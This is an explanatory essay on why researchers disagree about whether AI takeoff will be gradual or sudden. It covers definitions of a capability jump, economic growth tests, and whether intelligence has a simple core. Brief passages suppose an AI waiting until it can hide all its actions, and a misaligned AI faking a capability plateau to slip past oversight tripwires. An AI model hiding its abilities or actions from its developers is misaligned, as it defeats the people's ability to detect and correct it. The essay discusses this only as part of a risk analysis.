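# Why the disagreement over continuous or sudden AI takeoff persists

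## What the two sides claim about how superhuman AI will arrive

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It begins around artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level, and leads to superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Neither threshold is exact. In a report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines AGI more strictly, as an AI that could readily perform about 100 per cent of cognitive tasks.

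Researchers who expect an AI takeoff disagree about whether it will be continuous or sudden. The continuity camp expects capability to rise through intermediate steps, possibly quickly, so that systems somewhat short of AGI will have changed the world before AGI appears. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, hold this view. The discontinuity camp expects a sudden jump that earlier trends would not have predicted, in a world that still looks much like today's. Its most prominent member is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defends a newer version of the view.

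People who work on AI risk care whether takeoff is gradual or sudden because each calls for different preparation, as Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). A gradual takeoff leaves time to test systems slightly below human level and to bring governments in, though no single actor would control the outcome. A sudden one gives little warning, so researchers would need to work out beforehand, without trial and error, how to give such an AI the right aims. Whoever built the first such AI would control the process.

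A large language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then train further on tasks. Today's leading AI systems are built on these models. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Recursive self-improvement is a repeating loop in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI.

### The debate from 2008 to 2025

The disagreement took its lasting form in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is the participants' word for an AI improving itself very rapidly.) Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can burst out and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would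 help it build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why this would be different for a small group of AI minds.

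Yudkowsky replied that human inventions, including writing and science, don't change the human brain, which does the improving. An AI that rewrites its own code would have no such fixed part. He illustrated the difference with a bond. A constant investment earns a total that grows in a straight line, *y = m·t*. If the investor puts the returns into more bonds, growth depends on the total already reached, *dy/dt = m·y*, and the total grows exponentially, *y = e^(m·t)*. Yudkowsky argued that a whole chain of such processes, fed back into itself, should either die out or grow explosively. He thought it unlikely that returns would diminish at exactly the rate that produces gradual growth. He made no numerical forecast because he expected real development to have too many bottlenecks and windfalls to follow any equation. His claim that a smooth takeoff needs a coincidence therefore rests on his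 judgement about how feedback behaves, which Hanson did not share.

Ten years later, Christiano (2018) gave the continuity camp a simpler argument in *Takeoff speeds*. It is easier to figure out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would transform the world almost as much as the real one. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano called this "slow takeoff" and proposed testing it by whether world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. The name has caused confusion because AI affects the world sooner, relative to the arrival of superintelligence, in his slow takeoff than in a fast one. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three.

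In September 2021 Yudkowsky commented on the essay passage by passage, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains his comments and the conversation that followed. He agreed that powerful inventions have predecessors, since the first nuclear pile to go critical was almost critical an hour earlier. But he denied that a predecessor with most of the technology has most of the effect. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, contained very little new technique in his view, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. He also thought the world itself has thresholds. For example, an AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. Finally, an AI able to redesign itself might pass through the intermediate stages inside one laboratory. Yudkowsky therefore expected the world economy to keep growing at around 5 per cent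 a year until superintelligence ended it.

According to Alexander, Christiano answered the point about self-improvement by saying that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and will already be useful. By this point the two men were arguing about what share of the impact would come with a given share of the technology, and neither had a way to measure it.

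Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a sudden takeoff for different reasons. He believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, however much compute and engineering companies put into them. He expects someone to eventually find another kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, which he thinks has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He guesses that once this algorithm does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. At the low end, a single training run would be enough. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that starts from today's kind of system and allows millions of person-years for the same progress.

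Byrnes explains the contrast with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence rises faster when more effort goes into improving it and slower when improvement is harder. Forecasters who expect language models to produce a fast takeoff assume that improvement is hard and becoming harder, but that effort, much of it from AI, grows even faster. Byrnes assumes that improvement will be easy once researchers have the right algorithm. He therefore expects a sharp takeoff without a surge of effort, and thinks recursive self-improvement would only shorten the end of an already short period. Hanson's objection to UberTool does not fully apply to this argument, which requires no self-improving team but does require that the thousands of small insights be unnecessary.

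Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes with an argument recognisably like Christiano's. He argued that people will have a weaker version of the algorithm before anyone has the complete one, and that they may combine it with language models and run it on very large clusters of chips. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, someone will have used much more hardware to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research. Byrnes presents his figures as guesses ("I dunno, maybe"), and Greenblatt's timetable is also a guess.

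### What both camps accept

All of these people think superhuman AI is possible, and none expects a leisurely approach to it. Alexander estimates that world output now doubles about every 25 years, so even the four-year doubling in Christiano's slow scenario would be faster than any in economic history. Hanson, the most gradualist of the group, has argued that growth after the transition could double the economy in weeks or months.

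Both sides also agree that a continuous takeoff can go badly, though people outside the debate often miss this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the point algebraically, with *G* as the gap between what AI can do and what human controls can handle. *G* grows whenever AI capability grows faster than control capability, even without a sudden jump. The paper adds that the algebra alone doesn't establish whether control does lag behind, or whether the gap ever becomes large enough to matter.

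The worry also has a behavioural version. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares a sudden takeoff to switching on a particle collider or setting off the first atomic bomb, where everybody can see the threshold and someone can demand an assessment before anyone crosses it. When capabilities grow slowly, researchers may take each small step without evaluating the risk every time. The essay acknowledges that this is a guess from a couple of examples. It also gives the main reason for thinking a slow takeoff is safer, which is that people could study and experiment with weaker systems before any became capable of catastrophe. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for the slow route on grounds of safety, but it claims only that this route is safer than the alternatives, so it could still be dangerous.

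### Continuity, speed and concentration

Much confusion in this debate comes from treating "gradual", "slow" and "shared among many projects" as one idea. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that models the risks of advanced AI, separates them. It uses "discontinuity" to mean a very large, sudden jump that extrapolating the previous trend would have missed, and "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up AI research until progress is nearly vertical over a large range. How fast the economy then grows and whether there are many comparably powerful systems or only a few are separate questions. The paper's summary of the published positions follows, with a sceptic added.

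| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump around human level, apart from self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Ever faster, no significant intermediate doublings | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
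| Many comparable systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As the first row shows, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, so a person can accept that AI will improve AI and still belong to the continuity camp. The two disagree about how capable AI will be when the explosion starts and how many projects will be near the frontier.

The questions are separate but related. If there is a jump, a single leader is likely, because one project presumably makes the jump first. Without a jump, there may still be only a few leaders if the fixed costs of entry are high. Speed also affects concentration, as Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed briefly in 2008. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years rather than one week. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that a project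 could keep a secret for two years, though doing so would be difficult.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that reaching AGI soon does not imply a discontinuous path beyond it, and suggests that even the scenario *AI 2027* may be consistent with gradual takeoff. Byrnes counts *AI 2027* among the work that shares his view that takeoff will be pretty sharp. Both readings are fair, because in the scenario language models improve steadily but the world changes radically within months.

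### How opinion divides now

Byrnes estimates, from impression rather than a survey, that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence. In support, he lists "pretty much everyone" at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several policy institutes, and says he scrolled through 20 posts on a specialist forum before finding one that did not concern today's models or assume that they would scale. He is probably right that his own view is rare. But the 95 per cent does not measure agreement with Christiano, because it includes people who expect the last stretch to be very abrupt by ordinary standards, as *AI 2027* predicts.

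AI researchers more broadly have no consensus even on the intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities, and describes the field as divided over the risks, timing and possibility of recursive improvement. Interviews with 25 selected experts cannot show how common each view is in the field. They also concern the explosion, on which Yudkowsky and Christiano already agree, so they provide little evidence about which of the two has more support.

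Some people doubt that any takeoff is coming. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the arguments of speakers on AI risk into chains of premises. In one chain, current progress is narrow and gradual, true general intelligence may need major breakthroughs beyond deep learning, and so catastrophe is not imminent. Byrnes accepts the premise about breakthroughs but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that current progress gives no warning of what will follow the breakthrough because it has not happened yet.

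### The cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer, if it changed, would change a person's conclusion. Byrnes names his own when he says that he differs from most safety researchers because they expect language models to scale to superintelligence and he does not. The disagreement between the camps has several such questions underneath it:

- Which measure of progress should decide whether a jump has happened, given that one curve can look steady while another leaps?
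- Does general intelligence have a simple core, a compact learning method that accounts for most of it?
- Does AI progress come mainly from a few deep insights or from many small improvements?
- Are large language models on the path to AGI, or will it take a different kind of system?
- Is the better precedent the evolution of human intelligence, which looks abrupt, or the history of ordinary technology, which mostly does not?
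- How much weight should a forecaster give to past trends, and how much to models of the mechanism that produces them?

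## What counts as a jump

Whether a curve shows a jump depends on what someone plots and against what. The definitions in use differ enough that one AI system can be a jump under one of them and ordinary progress under another, so two people could agree about every event on the way to superintelligence and still disagree about whether a jump took place.

### Two cliffs

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit compares two cliffs. One is the Heaviside step function, which equals 0 up to a certain point and 1 from there on. The other is a slope so steep that it looks like the same step from a distance, such as the logistic curve *y = 1/(1 + e^(−kx))* when *k* is large. However large *k* is, the logistic curve passes through every value between 0 and 1, while the step function takes none of them.

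If AI capability rises continuously, however steeply, systems will exist at every intermediate level along the way. Kulveit describes these systems as "somewhere in between", such as an AI that is slightly superhuman in some field but still bad at planning to kill everyone, or one that tries to deceive its developers but does it clumsily. If capability jumps, there are no such systems. Researchers who expect a jump therefore divide AI into two kinds. The weaker kind cannot reason far from its training data or deceive competently, and is too weak to kill people or help much with safety research. The stronger kind can do all of these things, and what people learnt about the weaker kind may not apply to it. Kulveit suspects that these intuitions come more from how people do mathematics than from observation, and adds that people who assume a break in one quantity tend to assume breaks in the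 others too.

In-between systems matter because they would give researchers practice. Kulveit imagines a developer who trains a large model and constantly checks its performance on "tripwires", tasks that test for deception. If capability is continuous, the model will not go from very bad at deception to lethally good at it in one training step. The developer sees the score rise and can pause and experiment on an AI with real deceptive tendencies. Yudkowsky thinks this practice is worth little. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* describes his argument that people must still prevent an AI takeover on the first critical try, however gradual the approach. Christiano agrees that there will be a first critical try, but thinks people can learn from the experiments and failures before it.

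Mathematical continuity is too weak to support the tripwires. Readers of *Continuity Assumptions* pointed out that nobody builds a continuum of AIs, and that the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was one discrete step. Even if capability follows a continuous curve, a steep enough curve can pass through every intermediate level between two checks. One reader suggested a stronger condition, Lipschitz continuity, which caps the rate of change. If capability can rise by at most *L* units a day, a developer who checks every *d* days knows that it has risen by at most *L·d* since the last check, and can make *d* small enough to catch any dangerous rise. A developer who does not know *L* cannot tell how often to check. Kulveit's tripwires therefore depend on an empirical assumption about how much a single training step can do.

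Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the horizontal axis, which can be calendar time, the training of one system, or a series of systems. A comment under *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* argues that a leap inside one training run matters only if it puts the new system far ahead of the previous one. In 2018 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, granted that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, had no massive discontinuity in its own learning curve. But its designers had taken apart and rebuilt the older architecture, and the new system had a much steeper curve. He thought the main question was whether early AGI would come from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems with steeper ones.

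Yudkowsky also expects that somebody will be able to fit a smooth trendline to the arrival of AGI afterwards. After the Wright brothers flew, anyone could fit their aircraft into a larger story about travel and industry, but he doubts that the story would have helped anyone predict the aircraft. For the discontinuity camp, then, a smooth trend is an objection only if someone could have identified it beforehand.

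### Three yardsticks

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure a jump. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures a jump by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. Chess programs, for example, made a jump of a bit over five years in 2007. AI Impacts considers large jumps extremely rare across technologies.

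Greenblatt used a threshold of this kind in his reply to Byrnes, a jump at least as big as two years of overall AI progress. He equated this with perhaps 400 times the effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms), which implies that effective compute now grows about twentyfold a year. He added that the conversion might not mean much if today's methods have limits that no amount of compute can overcome. He put the chance of such a jump at about 10 per cent before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20 per cent at any point before AI far surpasses human level.

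Under Christiano's economic test, by contrast, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The test replaced definitions based on elapsed time, such as Bostrom's, which AI Impacts summarises as minutes to days for a fast takeoff and decades or centuries for a slow one. But a takeoff can be fast under Christiano's test without matching Yudkowsky's scenario. Christiano gave the "crazier world" that Yudkowsky imagines only a 10 to 20 per cent chance, less than he gave a fast takeoff.

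An argument about *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* showed that the test also has little to do with smoothness. The essay divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. If the AI part starts tiny but grows much faster, it has no major effect on total output until just before it dominates, so output could grow suddenly even if technical progress is slow. A reply worked through the case in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so that total output is the sum of the two parts.

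Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output, *a*, multiplies by *g* every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when 1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2). If AI output triples every year, *a* is 1 at that point. Total output has grown from just over 1 to 2 in the previous four years, and ordinary growth in human output, which the model leaves out, would make this a full doubling, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year, *a* is only ½, total output has grown by about half in the previous four years, and the takeoff is fast. AI output grows as a smooth exponential in both cases. Under Christiano's test, a takeoff in this simple model is slow if AI output grows about threefold a year or less, and fast if it grows faster.

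Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects to defining takeoff by economic growth at all, because he thinks AI could, and probably will, bring the world to a point of no return well before growth accelerates. Price indices also understate extreme progress when it is uneven. If half of a fixed basket of goods becomes ten times cheaper and the other half stays the same price, the basket costs 55 per cent of its old price. Even if the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket still costs about 50 per cent.

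### A worked example

Suppose that a benchmark score has doubled every 7 months, and that a company releases a model one month after its predecessor with eight times the score. Eight times is three doublings, which at the old rate would have taken 21 months. Only one month has passed, so the model is 20 months ahead of trend:

*months ahead = 7 × log₂(8) − 1 = 20*

Someone who reserves the word "jump" for ten years of progress at once would not count this 20-month gain. A ten-year jump would take about 17 doublings, or roughly 160,000 times the predecessor's score. But the gain is only four months short of Greenblatt's 24-month threshold, provided that it extends well beyond this benchmark, since he was talking about AI progress overall. At his conversion rate, 20 months corresponds to about 150 times the effective compute.

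A jump in a model's benchmark score would not show up as a jump in world output. With a doubling time of 25 years, output grows by a little over 0.2 per cent a month, and the score has no effect on it until firms put the model to work.

Now suppose that the company used eight times as much compute to train the new model, and that scores on this benchmark have always risen in proportion to compute. On a graph of score against compute, the new model falls on the existing trend line. The jump was in spending, and a forecaster who knew the budget would have predicted the score. AlphaGo may be an example. Kulveit notes that the jump in Go looks much less pronounced when progress is plotted against learning effort instead of time. One suggested explanation is that DeepMind, the laboratory that built AlphaGo, spent far more on the game than any rival had. This supports the continuity camp only if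 nobody could raise spending on AGI so abruptly. Such an increase seems much harder now that several very large companies are competing to build it.

The figure of 20 months also depends on how the forecaster extends the trend, and AI Impacts says it uses judgement here. If only the last two scores before the new model were available, 4 and 8, seven months apart, two trends would fit them equally well. If scores double every seven months, the new model's score of 64 is 20 months early. If they rise by 4 points every seven months, it is 97 months early, or about eight years.

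Whether progress looks like a jump depends on the scale used to measure it. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. One of his examples uses the time horizon, the length of task, measured by human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured a time horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its next version, Opus 4.6. If capability rises in proportion to the time horizon, this one update was a greater advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis thinks is absurd. The same update is about 1.3 doublings of the time horizon, and he finds that each doubling corresponds to roughly 6 percentage points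 on METR's set of tasks, so it can also look like a gain of about 8 points.

Smooth change in one quantity can produce abrupt change in another through arithmetic alone. Suppose an AI must get all 50 steps of a task right. If its reliability on each step is *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*^50. As *p* rises from 95 to 99 per cent, its chance of completing the task rises from about 8 to 61 per cent. In *takes on takeoff*, Leo Gao accepts that steady growth in inputs such as compute can produce such jumps downstream, and doubts that this is a real point of dispute. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* accordingly warns against reading bumps in scores as major accelerations in AI progress.

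Measuring a jump in years of progress avoids part of the problem, because a given trend reaches a given score on the same date whether the graph shows the score or its logarithm. But people usually extend the trend that looks like a straight line, and which trend looks straight depends on the axis.

### From preschool level to superintelligence in 24 hours

A commenter on Kulveit's essay asked whether a true discontinuity differs in practice from a continuous climb from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence over 24 hours. Kulveit thought it did, because a system able to learn that fast would probably have had precursors that already learnt fast and generalised well, so the world around it would look different. Developers who control the training can also slow it down or stop it.

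The commenter then imagined a version without precursors, in which someone thinks of a radically new learning algorithm tomorrow and starts a training run. The system goes from random settings to preschool level in the first 24 hours and reaches superintelligence in the next 24. The commenter did not think this realistic, but the scenario meets Kulveit's definition of continuity and seems to give none of the benefits he listed.

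Both AI Impacts' measure and Greenblatt's would count this as a jump if the best earlier systems were anything like those of 2022, because the new one would be many more than two years ahead of them. Christiano's test would class the takeoff as fast, since the economy had no chance to double over four years first. Only a graph of capability against training time shows a smooth rise. Greenblatt has estimated the chance of a similar scenario at about 3 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for a jump worth two years of progress. In that scenario, a small team with fewer than the equivalent of 32 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, takes an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI.

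Kulveit replied that the developer still has to choose to continue past human level, and that sensible oversight would notice and stop the run. An earlier, smaller disaster might have frightened developers into adopting that oversight. Another reader objected that a misaligned AI could fake a plateau at about human level until it had become much stronger. Such oversight works only if the AI does not hide its ability, and a continuous takeoff does not guarantee that.

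A further comment gave probably the most useful definition in the exchange. It said a continuous change is effectively discontinuous once it fits inside "your OODA loop", the military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. On this definition a jump is any change that finishes before people can respond, so whether a change counts depends on people's response speed as well as on the AI. The first commenter, who forecast a climb of a year or two, expected people to squander even two years but agreed that thirty would be different. Kulveit saw a decent chance of stopping at or before human level in the two-year case, because AI might become good at manipulating people, or frighten them in some other way, before it became fully general. By then the two agreed on the shape of the curve but disagreed about how quickly developers and governments would react.

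### Gaps between milestones

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2026 that people should stop relying on the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff. He called Christiano's economic threshold arbitrary and saw no reason to think separately about the worlds on either side of it. He also said the terms come with hidden assumptions, for instance that in a slow takeoff the public will have recognized the danger, or that alignment will be much easier. He would rather people say when they expect a given milestone, or how much time they expect between two milestones. His examples of milestones are the automation of coding, of all AI research and of nearly the whole economy, and a thousandfold increase in the Earth's energy output.

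Davidson forecasts a takeoff that is continuous but fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expects about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The review compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

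A commenter replied to Larsen that the names are bad but the spectrum from smooth to sharp is sensible and has been one of the main cruxes in AI safety for about ten years. The commenter thought that swapping milestone dates turns an argument about people's underlying models into shallow forecasting of timelines.

Larsen's proposal makes forecasts easier to check, because a milestone either arrives by its date or does not. But the reply better explains what divides the two camps, because people with opposite beliefs can forecast the same gap between milestones. Suppose one person believes that scaling up one method will work all the way to superintelligence, which needs 10³⁴ operations, and that the first AI able to transform the economy needs 3 × 10³³. If compute grows a little over threefold a year, this person expects the milestones to be about a year apart, with smooth progress throughout.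 Someone who expects a missing algorithm to be discovered, followed by a year of rapid improvement, gives the same forecast. The first person would study today's systems closely for warnings, while the second would expect the most important system to differ from them in kind.

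## Whether intelligence has a simple core

Anyone who expects one missing algorithm to transform AI within a year must think that a single algorithm can supply most of general intelligence. Byrnes argues that intelligence is mainly a compact, general method of learning, and that a system with this method can go on to acquire any skill. Hanson argues that intelligence is mainly a large stock of separate skills, knowledge and tools that took a long time to build up and that no single discovery could replace.

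### The argument from the brain

Byrnes begins with what people can do unaided. Groups of humans have founded companies and built them up to a billion dollars of revenue a year, and he thinks no existing AI could do this without people stepping in to keep the project on track. Human brains manage it, so some algorithm can. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that this algorithm must be fairly simple:

1. The human genome is small, so the brain design it carries has to be simple enough to fit.
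2. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles most complex thought, is more or less one learning system repeated throughout, and it starts out in a random state.
3. This one design, without modification, invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah.
4. A compact learning algorithm far more powerful than today's AI therefore exists, and researchers could find it.

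Byrnes disagrees with most other people who expect AGI about what the brain's generality implies. Economists tend to think that people will have to adapt AI to each new industry, and many AI researchers think that AI will do the adapting. Byrnes expects that neither people nor AI will need to adapt it. There are about 8 billion copies of roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to take up industrial design can figure it out. Someone operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain first.

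He also guesses that one gaming graphics chip might be enough to train the algorithm to human level, with about a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. This depends on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend the guess in the essay.

### How much the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying up to two bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons. Recording one bit about each connection would take more than 10,000 times the genome's capacity, so the genome cannot specify them individually. It must contain rules by which the brain grows and learns, with experience supplying most of the detail, and so far this favours Byrnes.

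But 750 megabytes is only an upper limit. A program a hundredth of that size would still have nearly 200,000 lines of code, which few engineers would call simple. The genome's size rules out an enormous design, but doesn't show the design is small enough for someone to discover all at once.

Greenblatt thinks the brain looks far more complex than a language model. Byrnes replied that people easily overstate its complexity. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, a view that Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains for general readers. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work, though at birth it produces little of use. The argument for a simple core requires only this subsystem to be simple, and many of the genome's instructions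 may concern the rest of the brain. Greenblatt answered that even the parts that learn from scratch are probably much more complex than a language model's learning algorithm. Counting the brain's details can't settle the dispute, because nobody knows which ones matter for learning. Byrnes notes that there are dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do.

### How uniform the cortex is

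The idea of a uniform cortex owes a lot to cell counts. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans* (2022) recounts that early studies found 80 to 120 neurons in cylinders of cortex 30 micrometres wide, across several areas and species. The main exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, with about 270. Neuroscientists later proposed a "canonical microcircuit", a standard pattern of connections that repeats across the whole cortex. They worked it out from recordings in the visual cortex of cats, and according to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026), whether it holds across species is still an open question.

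Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, object that most cortical areas are unlikely to be wired like primary visual cortex, which is perhaps the most extreme area, with very densely packed cells in sharply distinct layers. Most other areas have fewer cells and blurrier layers. In macaques and marmosets, one common type of neuron has more elaborate branches in each successive visual area towards the front of the brain. Even in the small, smooth cortex of the mouse, *Cross-Regional Gradient of Dendritic Morphology in Isochronically-Sourced Mouse Supragranular Pyramidal Neurons* (2018) found that neuron shape varies by region, and took this as evidence against a uniform circuit.

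Other neuroscientists give more weight to what the areas have in common. *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* (2021) finds "enormous support" for the canonical circuit in similarities across the cortex. *Whole-Brain Evaluation of Cortical Microconnectomes* (2023) takes the middle position that regions share a common design but each has its own profile of connections.

Byrnes's argument depends more on the cortex having a uniform way of learning than on it having uniform anatomy. Engineers can train a wide neural network and a narrow one with the same algorithm, and areas of cortex might likewise differ in size and density while learning in the same way. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* (2020) similarly explains differences in layer thickness as one circuit handling different workloads. But this account, though sympathetic to uniformity,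 covers only sensory cortex, because there is evidence that frontal cortex performs different computations. This exception is a problem for Byrnes because planning depends heavily on frontal cortex. The evidence fits a family of related circuits better than a single circuit. Byrnes says his argument also works for the brain as a whole, whose design had to fit in the genome whatever the cortex is like, but the genome sets only a very loose limit on how complex that design could be.

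### Knowledge that people inherit

The same brain design produced both farming and rocketry, but it took many people building on one another's work. People with essentially modern brains lived for a few hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and a rocket engineer starts from what thousands of predecessors worked out.

Hanson builds his account of intelligence on this kind of inheritance. He contrasts "architecture", the basic design of a mind, with "content", everything the mind has acquired. In the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky republished, he describes humanity's main heritage as innovations that accumulated steadily, in bodies and minds and later in the practices of hunting, farming and industry. He argues that content also speeds up learning, so a mind that knows little will learn slowly even if its design is good. In a 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a group of humans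 with improved brains living alone in a forest. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has far more content to draw on. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from history, arguing that humans overtook other animals, which had millions of years longer to adapt, because humans had the right architecture.

As an example of learning without inheritance, Byrnes says that children who grow up without any grammatical language will create one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained without any grammatical text would not. This suggests an ability that language models lack. However, the children created the language together, after new schools brought them into contact in the late 1970s, and younger pupils then made it more regular. So the group also accumulated content that no child would have produced alone.

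The history of AI gives each side some support. In 2008 Hanson thought well of Cyc, a project to give a computer general knowledge by entering facts by hand. Yudkowsky dismissed it, and language models have since far surpassed it. Yudkowsky later pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that became superhuman at Go in 2017 without studying any human games, as a sign that accumulated human skill was unnecessary. Hanson considered this weak evidence because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content.

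Language models fit Hanson's view better, because they absorb a large share of everything people have written. But they learn it with a fairly simple and general method, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Cyc, so both men can cite language models as support. It is still unclear how much content a better method would need, though Byrnes thinks it would need far less. Even if he is wrong, acquiring that content may delay a new kind of AI much less than it delayed humanity, because so much of it is already in writing and a machine can copy it.

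### One factor behind many scores

If performance depends on a compact general ability, systems that are good at one task should tend to be good at others. Psychologists have long looked for this pattern in people. Human scores on a wide range of mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, and a single general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation, as David Ilić and Gilles Gignac report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (2024).

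The general factor is the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. If there are *K* tests and every pair has correlation *r*, its share of the variation is

*share = r + (1 − r)/K*

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 54 per cent. With a correlation of 0.73 it is 75 per cent.

That higher figure is typical of AI. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 (*Benchmark correlations*). The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI also publishes an index that sums up each model in one number, and its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looked for a general factor in the data behind the index.

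Several groups have run similar analyses. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) took its scores from a public leaderboard. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the same leaderboard and counted each reasoning setting of a model separately. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) studied a few older benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) covered six areas of creativity.

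| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks or areas | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About half |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The share of variation that one factor explains tends to fall as the number of tests rises. This is only suggestive because the methods differ, but we would expect it if the factor partly reflected how similar the tests are. The number of factors is also uncertain. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variation, but up to three are larger than random data would produce.

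Time also inflates the general factor. Later models are better at nearly everything, so a collection that runs from GPT-2 to the newest systems will show high correlations even between unrelated skills. When Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the general factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. With only 96 entries, the 95 per cent interval for that change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Zhu also hid models' scores on benchmarks of professional work or tool use and estimated them from the models' other scores. With the linear methods that fitted best, one overall average accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent.

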